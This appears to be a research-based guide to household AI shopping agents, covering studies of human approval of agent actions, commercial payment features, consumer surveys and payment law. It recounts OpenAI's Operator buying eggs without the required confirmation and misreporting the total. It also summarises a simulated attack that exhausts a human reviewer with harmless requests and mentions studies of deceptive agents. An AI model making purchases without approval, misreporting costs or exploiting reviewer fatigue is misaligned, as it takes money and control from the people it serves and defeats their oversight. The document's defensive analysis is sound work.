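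There is little reason to trust the shopping model to spot the danger unaided. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) included safety-critical decisions in a shopping test that 35 experts helped to write. GPT-5.2 scored 17.76% and Gemini 3 Pro 15.82%. The paper lists weak judgement of risk among the causes of failure, along with poor checking of several requirements at once. However, the scores cover much more than safety, and newer models are probably better.

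The agent may not see the offer, because some shops let the person collecting the order choose a replacement, and the agent learns of it from the receipt. The household should therefore switch off substitutions for the biscuits in its shop account, if the shop allows it, so that the setting applies whatever the agent does. Whoever unpacks the bags should still read the packet, because listings go out of date and people pick up the wrong box.

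## Studies of people who approve an agent's actions

In the biscuit example, a child's safety could depend on how carefully a parent on a train reads a message. Many safeguards for household agents similarly end by asking a person a question. Researchers have only recently begun to test how well people answer such questions, mostly using simulated office or programming tasks.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

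In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran the experiment closest to a household setting. The 113 participants, American adults who did not work in the software industry, each supervised a fictional assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the person had asked, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance nobody had requested or reading private messages.

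Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Case by case (34 people).** The participant approved or refused every action.
- **Model review (44 people).** An AI model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the participant.
- **Standing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

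| | Case by case | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the case-by-case group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model-review group (3.2 to 25.8), though the second difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. The rules cut the number of requests by about 40% but did not reliably save time.

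"Model review" is a slightly misleading name, because the model never refused any action. It correctly referred all seven overreach actions to the participants for approval, but they approved nearly half of them.

Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which could have skewed the comparison. The gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, among the 94 people from the original assignment, but only 16 of them had used rules.

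### Why "ask" gave so little protection

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision until the agent requests approval, although it looks like a cautious middle option.

The 35 participants faced 245 attempts at overreach in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133 of them, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules.

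Before the simulated day, all participants answered general questions about what they would let an assistant do alone. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received a request of the same kind, and in 24 of those the participant approved it. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have been approving requests without much thought. Yan did not collect their reasons.

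It is also unclear why the rules group approved more than the others when they saw the same request. Part of the gap could arise because people with a "never" rule for a category received no requests in it. This explains little of the gap for spending, because 31 of the 35 had chosen "ask".

### Two purchases that nobody requested

| Unrequested purchase | Approved, case by case | Approved, model review | Approved, standing rules |
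|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

Even if the four people in the rules group who received no request had all refused, 54% of the group would have bought each extra.

The ride that participants had requested cost $35, more than either extra. A $30 approval threshold would have triggered a question about the ride but allowed the insurance and the lounge pass without one. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked both extras, but also the ride. A useful rule would distinguish the purchases by purpose, such as "pay for the ride and add nothing to it". Yan suggests narrower rules of this sort, based on the recipient, amount or purpose.

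Approving overreach is not always a mistake. Yan classified actions by whether the task required them, and a traveller might be glad of $12 insurance. The money was imaginary, and participants in the case-by-case group spent about eight seconds on each request, so people may take more care with their own card. But seven bad requests in eighteen is a far higher rate than a household would see, and a long run of harmless requests could make people less careful. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to apply to groceries, though the tendency to accept cheap extras that look helpful probably does.

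People in all three groups reported feeling in control to a similar degree, so an account holder's feeling of control is poor evidence that the arrangement works.

Yan built software that reads the description of each tool an agent can use and decides which rule applies. In a separate test, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A spending cap enforced by the card issuer avoids this problem for card payments because it applies to every charge, whatever the tool is called.

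### How commercial agents ask for permission

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users mostly had to choose between frequent requests for approval and an automatic review that they could barely see or control. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, users had to approve every action covered by a permission setting as it came up, and could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such settings.

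The Claude chatbot offered the permission settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and its log marked the step as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, old sessions kept their access to a folder, and the app had no setting to revoke it.

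These tests covered email and files, and a draft email is much less serious than a payment. The companies may also have changed the products since. But an account holder can easily copy the method at home by setting the agent to ask before buying, telling it to buy something for $2 and seeing whether an approval request appears. After withdrawing the agent's permission to buy, they can repeat the instruction to check that it fails. It makes sense to repeat both checks after a major update.

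### How many requests a person can handle

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as approval requests accumulate. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Other users switch approvals off, as in 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). These reports do not show how common this is among all users, since people who had no trouble had little reason to write one.

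Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that a system can become less safe by asking more often. Every routine request uses up attention that a dangerous one may need later. Turan's model gives the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action at request number n:

chance of catching it = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never more than 1 or less than 0.2

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their attention declines. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

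If the agent asks too rarely, dangerous actions go ahead without review, and if it asks too often, a tired reviewer waves them through. The lowest risk lies in between:

| Capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
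| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan measured only part of this. The risk scores are real output from an AI guard that rated 125 programming actions, which Turan had labelled by hand. The fatigue is simulated. No human reviewers took part, and the harm from excessive asking follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with people. The disagreement over which actions are risky also comes from three AI models playing different kinds of reviewer.

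The simulation's numbers are also a poor match for a household. Two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, and the simulated reviewer never rested. A household with 20 payments a month would stay below a capacity of 25 even if the agent asked about every one, so the model would predict perfect decisions. Yan's participants did much worse than that with 18 requests or fewer. Those who received the most requests also blocked the most overreach, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the mistakes in that short session. Fatigue could still matter after months of routine approvals, which neither study covers.

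Turan's simulation also includes an attacker who hides one harmful action among many harmless ones. When the guard asked about 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough for the harmful one to get through 40% of the time. When it asked about only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. A grocery agent could accidentally create a milder form of this problem by asking nine trivial questions about substitutions before one that involves an allergy, so it should ask the allergy question first.

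### What a request should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the wording of an agent's approval requests. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the proposed actions broke a restriction that the user had set. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor an innocently named file that it had built from the raw invoices.

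Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

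Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect may not have helped further, because the interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 points includes zero. With 20 people per version, all these rates are rough. People also refused slightly more legitimate actions as the requests included more information, so a household would occasionally be missing an ingredient for dinner.

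For a purchase, the basic facts are the item, the total with delivery, the seller and the reason. The results suggest adding the account holder's own instruction and what the purchase adds up to. A bare "Approve $58?" could become:

> **Your order from FreshMart, your usual shop, has 11 items and comes to $58.00 including delivery.** Your instruction was "keep us stocked with milk", and two of the items are milk. This is the third order this week and brings the total to $174. You can cancel until 6 pm.

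The account holder can now see that nine items are unrelated to the instruction and that the week's spending is close to a $180 cap. The last sentence follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that requests should show whether the user can undo the action.

*Are You Sure?* (2026) found in a study of 303 participants that people are bad at spotting a deceptive agent. Payment software should therefore fill in the facts in an approval request from the cart and the spending record. Hossain and colleagues similarly took their facts from a recorder that doesn't rely on the agent's own account of its actions. The reason for the purchase is harder to verify because the agent usually has to write it, so the request should label it as the agent's explanation.

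A clearer explanation can also give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants used a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Asking before the checkout

By the time an agent asks for approval to pay, it has already made many of the choices. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were frustrated that Operator asked before placing an order but chose between several valid options without consulting them. An agent could add a delivery subscription to a grocery cart this way, and the final request would show it as one line among thirty.

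Checking an agent's work before the end of a task might help. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. When a model scheduled checks during the task to save time, tasks took 13.54% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The study measured convenience, so it doesn't show that these checks stop more bad payments.

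For a weekly shop, the natural time to ask for approval is after the agent has drafted the list and before it fills the cart, when correcting a mistake such as "12 large yoghurts" takes a few seconds. The agent needs to ask again at checkout only if the items or the total have changed from what the person approved.

### Which payments deserve a question

The evidence so far favours asking fewer questions and giving more information in each. The payments most worth asking about are those that go to a new seller, are hard to reverse or are unusual for the household. Nobody seems to have tested this combination in homes. The indirect case for it is that mistakes with these payments are more likely or harder to put right. It is also worth asking when product information is missing, which an automatic evidence check can detect.

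"Unusual" needs a definition that software can apply. It could mean a bill 25% higher than the one for the same month last year, a second grocery order on the same day or a new delivery address.

The table below compares two thresholds over an invented month of 20 payments. In the last column, the agent also asks about every new seller and every new subscription or trial.

| Payments in the month | Number | Ask above $25 | Ask above $75 | Ask above $75, and for new sellers and subscriptions |
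|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grocery orders, $10 to $24 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main grocery orders, $55 to $70 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Household goods from known shops, $30 to $60 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone and internet, $40 to $60 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gas and electricity, above $75 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First order from a new shop, $20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trial that renews at $39 a month, $1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
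| **Requests a month** | **20 payments** | **11** | **2** | **4** |

The lower threshold produces eleven requests and still misses the new shop and the trial. The approach in the last column catches both with four requests. At 33 seconds each, the median time for the most detailed requests in the Hossain study, eleven requests would take about six minutes a month and four would take about two. That difference is trivial, but a person who gets fewer requests is more likely to read each one.

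Yan proposes a countdown for purchases that the household can undo. The agent announces the purchase and goes ahead unless somebody cancels within a set time. This would suit a routine grocery order that the shop lets customers change until it starts picking the items. It would be a bad way to handle an energy contract, because silence would count as consent.

### Digests, random samples and planted errors

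Purchases that an agent makes without asking still need some review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists ways to keep reviewers attentive. It is a position paper about workplaces that draws on automation research, and it reports no trial of these methods with household payments.

One proposal is to review related actions together. At home, this could be a weekly digest of routine purchases, with anything new or more expensive at the top. Three $58 orders that each looked normal would then appear side by side. Because the digest comes after payment, it should arrive while the household can still return goods or cancel a trial. Someone also has to read it, so if nobody confirms it within, say, a week, the agent could go back to asking before each purchase.

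Checking a random sample of purchases is useful for questions that software can't settle, such as whether anybody wanted the more expensive coffee, though reconciliation should still cover every charge. The agent shouldn't choose the sample. Suppose the agent buys 100 items a month and somebody looks closely at ten chosen at random. If two of the 100 are unwanted, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is only 19%. If ten are unwanted, it rises to 67%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to notice that the agent keeps misjudging the family's taste, but a poor way to find a single bad purchase.

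Planting a known mistake in an agent's output tests how carefully a person is reviewing it. If they miss the mistake, their attention has probably slipped. Interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) showed that users could describe having overseen an AI less carefully, but might not recognize the lapse while it was happening.

At home, one adult could add a second bag of flour to the draft cart and see whether the other removes it. The test must not cost money or cause harm, so it should never involve an allergen, and whoever planted the item has to take it out before the order goes through. A few successes prove little, since a reviewer who catches six planted errors in a row could still be missing up to 39% of such errors, at the 95% confidence level. A miss is more informative and would be a good reason to change the requests or let somebody else take over for a while. Many couples will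 find this irritating, and for them reading the digest carefully is probably a better use of the time.

### Dividing the work between two adults

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who checks an agent should not be the one who benefits from the approval. Everyone in a family benefits from the groceries, so complete separation is impossible. But one adult can write the standing instructions and answer routine requests, while the other reads the digest and the card statement. The second adult did not approve the purchases, so they have less reason to assume the purchases were fine.

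The agent could require both adults to approve a few decisions, such as a new energy contract or a higher spending cap. Substitutions that involve an allergy should go to whichever parent knows the condition best, even if the other usually does the shopping. The adults could swap roles every few months, which also means both know how to stop the agent.

Two reviewers are not necessarily safer than one, because each may assume the other has looked. The digest should name the person responsible that week. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. At home, one partner could use the same records to control what the other buys. Couples can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which personal spending the digest leaves out. Someone who lives alone could get some of the benefit of a second reviewer by waiting a day before approving anything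 hard to reverse.

### Whether fewer requests mean less control

In Yan's study, the people who decided on all 18 actions blocked the most overreach. The results partly support an account holder who might object that the household gives up a decision whenever the agent stops asking about it. It is sensible for the agent to ask about every purchase in the first few weeks, when nobody knows how it behaves.

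But even those people approved 40% of the overreach, so a request gives less control than it seems to. It also matters whether an agent that doesn't ask makes the purchase or leaves it alone. In the rules group, "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions without asking the user. A household can likewise tell its agent never to add insurance, start a trial or pay a new bank account, and the account holder can still make exceptions personally. Such rules reduce requests and tighten control, but they occasionally block a purchase somebody wanted. The "never" rules set by Yan's participants blocked 11 necessary actions.

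When the agent buys without asking, the household no longer approves each purchase. Spending caps, lists of sellers and the weekly digest only partly replace that approval. Letting the agent buy this way seems reasonable for milk but not for anything irreversible.

Delegation can also weaken control gradually. Mitchell and colleagues draw on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator has when something goes wrong. Someone who hasn't done the shopping for a year may no longer know that $9 is too much for that cheese, and a well-designed approval request won't help much if the price looks normal to them. The remedy proposed for workplaces is to do the task regularly without the AI. A household could do one weekly shop a month by hand.

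## Services in use, reported mistakes and surveys of trust

Most services available to households in late 2026 leave the final payment to a person. The main exception is Amazon, which will buy an item automatically once its price falls to a level the customer has chosen. Walmart's setting for purchases without approval, due in November, would be another exception.

| Service | Does it ask before each payment? | Limits | Record | How to stop it |
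|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon auto-buy | No, only when the customer sets it up | A target price, one unit per item | Notification and order history | Cancel the request, or the order within 24 hours |
| Amazon Scheduled Actions | It fills the cart, and the customer pays | Conditions such as price or time since the last purchase | Cart and order history | Leave the cart unpaid |
| Link's wallet for agents | Yes, with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey | One amount at one seller | Log of every transaction | Disconnect the agent in Link |
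| ChatGPT's agent mode | Yes, by design | No bank transfers | On-screen account of its steps, and the shop's order history | Interrupt it, change its schedule or log it out of all websites |
| Instacart's app in ChatGPT | The customer pays on Instacart's website | The customer sees the whole cart before paying | Instacart's order history | Leave the cart unpaid |
| ChatGPT's bank connection | It cannot pay | Read-only access | Dashboard of spending, subscriptions and coming bills | Disconnect the account and delete the stored financial details |

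### Automatic purchases at Amazon

In a holiday guide updated in November 2026, Amazon gives the example of telling its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, to buy a pair of headphones when they cost $75 or less. The assistant then buys them with the customer's default payment method.

The customer approves this once, in advance. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* describes a test of the feature, under the assistant's earlier name, in which the shopper had to tick a box labelled "Auto Buy". According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, the assistant checks the price every 30 minutes, keeps a request active for up to six months and notifies the customer after ordering. The customer then has 24 hours to cancel.

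Slickdeals, a forum for bargain hunters, lists further limits on the early version, including one unit per item and 200 active requests per customer. Neither caps total spending. Two hundred requests at $25 each would authorize $5,000 of purchases, and a big sale could trigger many of them on the same day. Hardly anyone will set up 200, but someone who sets up a dozen in June may have forgotten half of them by November. A default card with a low limit would help, as would reviewing active requests monthly.

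Auto-buy is an odd fit for groceries because it responds to the price, while a household restocks when something runs out. It could work for products that keep, such as coffee or washing powder, but not for milk needed this week.

Scheduled Actions come closer to a standing instruction. They can put pet food or paper towels in the cart every month, and the customer then reviews the cart and pays. One of Amazon's examples is an instruction to add a sunscreen only if it drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought it in the last two months. The second condition guards against duplicates, which a spending cap can't do, although it presumably doesn't count sunscreen bought elsewhere, such as at a local pharmacy.

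A third feature, Buy for Me, orders from other shops using the customer's main address and credit card. The customer starts each purchase by tapping a button. AARP notes that Amazon's returns policy doesn't cover these orders, so customers may want to check the other shop's policy first.

### Link's wallet for agents

Link is a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. An AI agent shops on its own and then sends Link a "spend request", which Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* defines as a request to spend a specific amount at a specific seller. If the customer approves, Link issues a single-use payment credential, and the agent never handles the real card number. According to Link's help page, customers approve the amount of every purchase with a passkey, a fingerprint or their face.

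The companies' own descriptions differ on whether customers can relax this default. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says that customers review every request "today" and that spending limits are planned. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* says customers can already choose between approving each purchase and approving a budget for the agent to spend. Link's help page also lists accounts from the US, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore as eligible for the wallet, while Stripe's documentation lists only the US and Canada. The descriptions probably date from different stages of the launch. A household can use the $2 test purchase suggested earlier to find out what applies to its own account.

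Besides paying through Link, an agent may request access to the customer's connected financial accounts, according to Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*. An agent doesn't need this access to buy groceries, so the customer can refuse it.

### Grocery orders through ChatGPT

One of the two ways to order groceries through ChatGPT is to use a shop's app inside the chat. DoorDash's app, for instance, makes a shopping list from a recipe. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) reported that Instacart's app sends customers to Instacart's website to pay, though Shopifreaks had described it two weeks earlier as the only app with direct checkout. Forrester, a market research firm, found that most shops' ChatGPT apps also appear to send customers to the shop's website to pay.

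In the second, ChatGPT's agent mode operates the shop's website in its own browser. Users can set a task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly and, according to OpenAI's help page, can review and change all repeating tasks in one list. A weekly shop could run this way, but someone would still have to be available to approve the payment.

A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI used agent mode to order from Harris Teeter, an American supermarket chain. A security check blocked the shop's login page because its address contained long strings that looked like secrets. The writer asked the agent to log in to the website, and it then loaded the page and placed the order. Resolving the false alarm took one extra message, which seems acceptable for a check that may also stop a fraudulent page.

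### Assistants connected to a bank account

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting American Pro subscribers connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT. Quartz (2026) reports that the connection runs through Plaid, a company that links apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions and debts but can't move money. Thurrott, a technology news site, reports that ChatGPT also can't see full account numbers and that OpenAI planned to extend the feature to cheaper plans and free users. Perplexity, another AI company, offers a similar connection.

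A household would mainly use this for reconciliation. The dashboard lists active subscriptions, so it might reveal a $9.99 trial that nobody cancelled, but the bank's data don't include what the household ordered.

### The eggs that nobody ordered

The best-documented mistake by a household agent is still the purchase of a dozen eggs in February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, the Washington Post's technology columnist, had asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. His account, which the NZ Herald republished in full, allows a fairly complete reconstruction:

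1. Fowler gave Operator his address and logged it in to his grocery delivery services so that it could compare prices. The accounts had his credit cards saved in them.
2. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one service, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to see the final price.
3. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer.
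4. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

The eggs cost $13.19, but the total came to $31.43 after $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees.

OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other cases. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask, which implies that asking depended partly on the model's judgment.

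Two precautions would have helped. The request was for research, so Fowler could have removed the saved cards before he logged Operator in. He could also have made a wallet like Link the only means of payment, so that the agent would have had to send him a request for $31.43. The card company's alert did work; it reached him within minutes and didn't depend on the agent's report.

Fowler also asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan than his current one, which cost $68 a month. Operator reported one for $13, but it had missed a minus sign. The website showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than he was paying. When Fowler asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the right total and noted that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. On those figures, the new plan would have started at about $55 and risen to about $71, more than his old plan. An agent with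 authority to switch plans could have signed him up based on the first answer.

In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT's agent mode. AARP reports that this mode asks for permission before a purchase and that OpenAI trained it to refuse risky tasks such as bank transfers. The user can also interrupt it and take over the browser at any time. These changes address the failure in the egg case, but OpenAI had already promised before that purchase that Operator would ask for permission.

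### How much single cases can show

Fowler's report of the egg purchase is first-hand. He gave the instruction, received the charge and obtained OpenAI's reply. AARP's version and many others retell his story, so they all describe the same purchase.

In other first-hand accounts, the agents did as they were told. The Understanding AI writer received the groceries he ordered. Reporters at KSL, a broadcaster in Salt Lake City, had Amazon's assistant watch a product's price and buy the product when the price dropped, and they mention no mistake. They also raise the question of who pays when an AI buys the wrong thing, but as one for the future.

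None of this shows how often agents make unwanted purchases. Fowler's article mentions eight tasks, one of which ended in an unwanted purchase. Even if those tasks were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 53%. They were not random, because journalists choose tasks that make interesting stories, and this may make mistakes seem more common than they are. Mistakes may also be underreported, because someone who never reads the card statement will not report an extra $3 charge.

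A useful estimate would need figures from the companies, such as the number of automatic orders and the share that customers cancelled, returned or disputed as unwanted. Amazon must have at least the order and cancellation figures for its auto-buy feature, since it processes the cancellations itself. Surveys show how much authority people would be willing to give an agent, but they can't supply these figures.

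### Accenture's three kinds of delegation

Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, report a survey by the consulting firm Accenture. In January 2026 it questioned 25,590 people online in 16 countries. The results depend heavily on how much the agent would decide:

| What the agent would do | All purchases | Utilities, phone and insurance | Four other types of purchase, including groceries |
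|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out a specific task on instruction | 74% | 78.9% | 68.8% to 74.4% |
| Choose what to buy, with the customer approving before payment | 32% | 36.1% | 29.5% to 30.8% |
| Choose and buy within set limits | 9% | 12.5% | 7.0% to 8.6% |

The 74% covers tasks such as returning shoes, renewing a subscription or reordering a product, so a standing instruction to reorder the same milk seems to belong in the first row. Accenture's example for the last row is an instruction to take over the grocery shopping, with creative meal plans and a limit of $200 a week. This leaves far more choices to the agent than the milk order does, so a person can consistently accept the milk order and reject the grocery instruction.

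People were most willing to delegate utilities, phone contracts and insurance. Wright and colleagues explain that consumers delegate tasks that feel like chores and keep making the choices that matter to them personally. But energy contracts are hard to undo, so willingness to delegate is a poor guide to where delegation is safe.

When it came to buying something on their behalf, 74% of respondents had more faith in a personal AI agent than in their best friend, but only 9% would let an agent buy alone. Many people wouldn't give their best friend a credit card, so preferring an agent to a friend doesn't mean they would let it buy without them.

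Respondents were also more than twice as likely to trust an agent from a brand or retailer as one from an AI company. Their reasons included the retailer's knowledge of their preferences and its good service. But a retailer's agent is the "bowling-shoe" kind, whose owner gains when the customer spends more. This may matter, since 26% of the survey's weekly generative AI users said they had bought a more expensive item because the AI made them more confident in the decision.

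All of these answers are about what people would do with agents that most of them had never used. An online survey also leaves out people who rarely go online, who are probably more cautious. Accenture has an interest in the subject, since it advises retailers on how to prepare for agents and urges them in its report to act now. Of the respondents, 31% said that trying cheap, low-risk purchases first would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, so the 9% could rise once people have some experience.

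### Visa's 23% and 61%

Visa (2026) commissioned the Harris Poll to survey 2,065 American adults in late May. Only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments on their behalf, although 72% had used an AI assistant. A larger share, 61%, trusted Visa to handle payments made through agents.

Visa presents the difference as evidence that a trusted payment brand can open up this market. With over 1,000 people answering about each brand, sampling error of about 3 percentage points can't explain a gap of 38 points. But the two questions are hard to compare, because one is about a technology and the other is about a company that people have known for decades. Visa's announcement doesn't give the exact wording, and some respondents may have meant only that they trust Visa to process a payment securely, which wouldn't help a household whose agent buys the wrong thing.

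The 23% is also consistent with Accenture's 9%, because trusting an AI system with a payment is a weaker commitment than letting it choose a product and buy it without asking, and the surveys covered different countries.

Other surveys also find that people are reluctant to let an agent pay. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* notes that some people are comfortable with an agent filling the cart by itself, but the vast majority of them don't want it to pay. The few who would allow this mostly have in mind routine or cheap purchases, or payments under strict preset rules. Visa's *74% of Asia Pacific Consumers Already Use AI to Shop* (2026), based on a survey of 14,764 people in 14 markets, similarly reports that people are more willing to browse with AI than to trust it with money.

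A late 2025 survey of 846 American consumers by the research firm Gartner (2026) is more useful in one respect, because it asked about experience. Of those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase, 54% said they had to double-check its accuracy. These shoppers may keep the last step for themselves less out of habit than in response to what they had seen.

### The end of Instant Checkout

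People's use of a buying feature is better evidence than their opinions of it. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy other companies' products inside ChatGPT. Users confirmed the delivery details and paid there, and the merchant sent the goods. OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

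Sales had been weak. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, told Modern Retail that it had not seen a large volume of sales. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, said that shoppers completed purchases about a third as often inside the chat as when they had to click through to Walmart's site. In a Forrester survey in March, people who regularly used AI chatbots to find information said they used them least often to complete purchases.

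There are at least four explanations:

- **Too few shops and poor product data.** Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* cites a report that only a dozen merchants on Shopify, a platform with millions of online shops, were live with the feature. Shopify itself put the number nearer 30. ChatGPT sometimes showed products that were out of stock. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* adds that OpenAI never built a system for collecting sales taxes.
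- **One item at a time.** Danker said customers feared that they would receive five boxes when they wanted everything in one, and that they didn't want to split a purchase from the cart they had already filled.
- **Merchants wanted to keep the checkout.** A shop that runs its own checkout can offer coupons, loyalty points and other products. OpenAI's own explanation is close to this one: the first version didn't give merchants enough flexibility.
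- **Shoppers preferred a familiar way to pay.** Search Engine Land quotes an analyst who holds that people default to checkouts they already trust, such as Apple Pay or Amazon's one-click button.

A shortage of shops can't fully explain why shoppers ignored the feature, because Etsy had millions of items on offer and Walmart's low figure comes from people who had the button in front of them. The merchants' wish for control explains why they were glad to see the feature go, but not why shoppers ignored it. The remaining explanations are the single-item checkout and the preference for familiar ways to pay, and Walmart's comparison can't separate the two. The comparison also wasn't an experiment, and the products sold in the chat may have differed from those that required a click.

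For a household, the problem of splitting a purchase matters most because a weekly shop, unlike a single lamp bought in a chat, may include thirty items and has to meet a minimum order and fit a delivery slot. Instacart told Modern Retail that it keeps checkout on its own site for a similar reason, since it can show current stock and prices there and handle substitutions.

Instant Checkout also differed from the agents in Accenture's last row because the buyer still had to confirm every order. Its failure is evidence that people didn't want to pay inside a chat, but it is little evidence of whether they would let an agent restock the kitchen from their usual supermarket.

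Amazon's published numbers don't settle that question either. *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (Axios, 2026) cites an executive as saying that more than 300 million customers used the company's shopping assistant in 2025, but that includes everyone who asked it a question about a product. The closest thing to a figure for groceries is an Instacart spokesperson's statement in March 2026 that only a very small percentage of the company's orders began with an AI agent.

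## Laws, bank terms and disputes over an agent's payments

Payment laws were written before shopping agents existed, and few disputes over an agent's purchases have become public. A household that wants its money back usually has to rely on rules about stolen cards and cards lent to a relative. The amount it recovers depends mainly on why the payment happened and the payment method the agent used.

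### One $240 order with three possible causes

Suppose a household means to spend $90 on groceries and finds a $240 order on its account. There are three possible explanations:

- **A stranger took over the agent.** A thief logged in to the agent's account and sent $240 of food to another address.
- **The agent exceeded its instructions.** The account holder wrote "spend no more than $90", and the agent spent $240. The food came to the right house.
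- **The agent followed its instructions and chose badly.** The account holder had $90 in mind but wrote only "get something really nice for the weekend".

If the household reports the payment promptly and the shop won't take the food back, the household would probably owe the amounts below. The European order costs €240, but only €90 was allowed.

| Cause | US credit card | US debit card | European payment account |
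|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger took over the agent | $0 | $0 to $50 | €0 to €50 |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | Probably $240 | Probably $240 | Unsettled |
| The agent chose badly | $240 | $240 | €240 |

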